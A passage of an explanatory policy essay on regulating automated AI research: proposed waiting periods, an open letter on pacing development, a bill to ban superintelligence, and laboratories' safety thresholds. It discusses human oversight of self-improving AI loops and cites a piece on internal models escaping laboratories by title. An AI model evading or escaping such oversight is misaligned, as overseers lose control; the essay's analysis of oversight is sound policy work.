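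Audits and embedded evaluators have fixed costs, which burden small companies more than large ones. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but 20% of a $100 million one. Limiting the law to frontier companies would spare most small firms, including the translation business. But a start-up approaching the frontier would face the full cost just as it began to threaten the established companies.

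The exemption for smaller models also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and alter. A law that goes further to meet Sacks's objection does less about those models.

The criticism applies less well to the waiting period, because its main burden is delay, which would fall mostly on the company with the strongest new model. If the law measured "significantly greater" against the best models already in use, a company that was catching up could keep working while the leader waited. An established company might still accept the delay in exchange for rules that kept new competitors out.

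In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei's first essay that competition was pushing companies towards bad outcomes, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. This conflict of interest would be a problem even if Amodei were entirely sincere. It supports having someone outside the industry write the rules, but does not necessarily count against a waiting period.

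Anthropic's own proposals have also varied in detail. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* describes a draft bill, leaked in October, that set the threshold for blocking a model at $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A company might break a waiting period without causing any visible harm, and a government that could only block models meeting that threshold could do little about it. The November outline is stricter because it includes the power to block internal training.

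Amodei now also wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm even if they follow the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both, although he considers Anthropic's overall standard of safety "woefully inadequate". A company seeking protection from competitors and lawsuits would probably want the opposite. But The Next Web reported in October that the leaked draft would have overridden some state laws, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. The text of an actual bill will therefore be better evidence of whether Anthropic seeks such protection than the essay or the accusation.

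Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could revive stalled legislation, but that the White House may not welcome it.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

AI company employees had made a more modest request in July, when their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the effort as preparation for slowing down if that becomes necessary. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

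The letter would remove no one's powers and impose no obligations. It addresses an obstacle to any later rule, the prisoner's dilemma named in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two laboratories might both prefer that both slow down, but each can gain by racing if the other slows down, and loses by holding back if the other races. Each therefore has a reason to race unless it can be confident that the other has slowed down too. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* makes the same point about countries and concludes that they would need ways to verify compliance with an agreement.

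A waiting period would be especially hard to check from outside. A large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, but asking a new model for research advice needs little of either and looks like any other use, so satellite images or electricity bills would not reveal a breach. Inspectors would need access to a laboratory's internal records, which countries may be reluctant to give each other.

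Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an OpenAI statement that AI may one day accelerate development so much that the world will need to slow it down. OpenAI did not specify how much acceleration would be too much. In November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with laboratories proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

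### Banning a product or banning a process

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban superintelligent AI. Their proposal, announced in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), would also temporarily pause advanced AI development and seek international agreements. The pause would last until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and the regulator would decide when and how developers could resume advanced projects. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reports that penalties would be comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

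With penalties that severe, developers need to know exactly what is illegal. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Read literally, that may already describe some existing models. The definition also covers systems that people could easily modify to reach that level. This closes a loophole, but a developer can't always know what a model could do with a better harness. R²Orch's Director, for instance, greatly improved a small model's results without changing its weights.

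This part of the bill restricts what developers may build, however they build it. It would allow an automated loop that produced better legal translators, but would ban a superintelligent system even if people had written every line of its code. According to a November report in Reason, Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would restrict the development process instead.

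Defining the process is just as difficult. If the offence is using AI to build better AI, it would cover Anthropic's engineers, RSIFlow's experiments on a small open model, the translation business, and long-standing tools such as automated searches for network designs. If the offence is building a successor with no human involvement, a company could avoid it by having an employee approve each step without reviewing it.

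A definition could avoid both problems by focusing on who makes the decisions. For example, the law could require a named person, with information that did not come from the AI, to choose the objective and tests and to approve each new frontier model before that model works on another. It would be a breach to run the loop without such a person or to give them only the AI's own summary. Courts would still have to judge whether the person had really understood the decision, but that question is more specific than whether a system had improved "itself". Limiting the rule to frontier models would exclude ordinary tools.

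### The laboratories' own thresholds

The leading laboratories also have voluntary safety frameworks that set thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic meets its threshold when AI doubles the company's pace. It told investors that it might soon meet this threshold, but Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has said it already does. The 14-day wait followed within weeks, and Amodei presents it as voluntary rather than required by the threshold.

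OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. OpenAI must then meet stricter security standards. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be progress equal to a full model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

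Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also separates acceleration from automation. The first level applies when AI has substantially sped up AI progress. The second applies when a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. Both levels call for stronger protection of the model's weights, and the second requires more than the first. The company also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of such models. Laboratories revise these frameworks, so later versions may differ.

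A laboratory working at twice its old speed because of AI would meet Anthropic's threshold as worded but fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold one. Thresholds based on sustained speed also give a late warning, because a laboratory that takes three months to confirm a fivefold speedup will have made progress in that time that would previously have taken 15 months.

Under all these frameworks, the company itself judges whether it has crossed the threshold that would require it to slow down, and it can rewrite the framework. METR doubted Anthropic's judgement on this, but could only publish its view. Under Amodei's proposed law, the government could block training even if the company disagreed.

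### When a supplier restricts its customers

A supplier can also limit commissioning by restricting what customers do with its models. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes measures on using the models for AI development. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic keeps that use for itself.

A supplier's restriction on using its model to build AI components limits customers but not the supplier's own development. An orchestrator that relied on Claude to build components might have to find another supplier, while Anthropic could go on using Claude to build Claude. Safety might justify the difference, because a supplier can supervise its own staff more closely than a customer's project. But the supplier also benefits commercially if competitors can't use its best development tool, and outsiders can't easily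 tell which reason matters more.

Such rules are also hard to enforce. A request to repair a program that loads data may look the same whether it comes from a bank or a rival laboratory. A customer could also split a project into small requests that don't mention training a model, or switch to a model with downloadable weights.

Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts the company's own research but not its customers'. As Amodei words it, his proposed legal wait would apply to both, because it restricts the model regardless of who is using it. During those 60 to 90 days, Anthropic could not reserve its newest model for building the next one.
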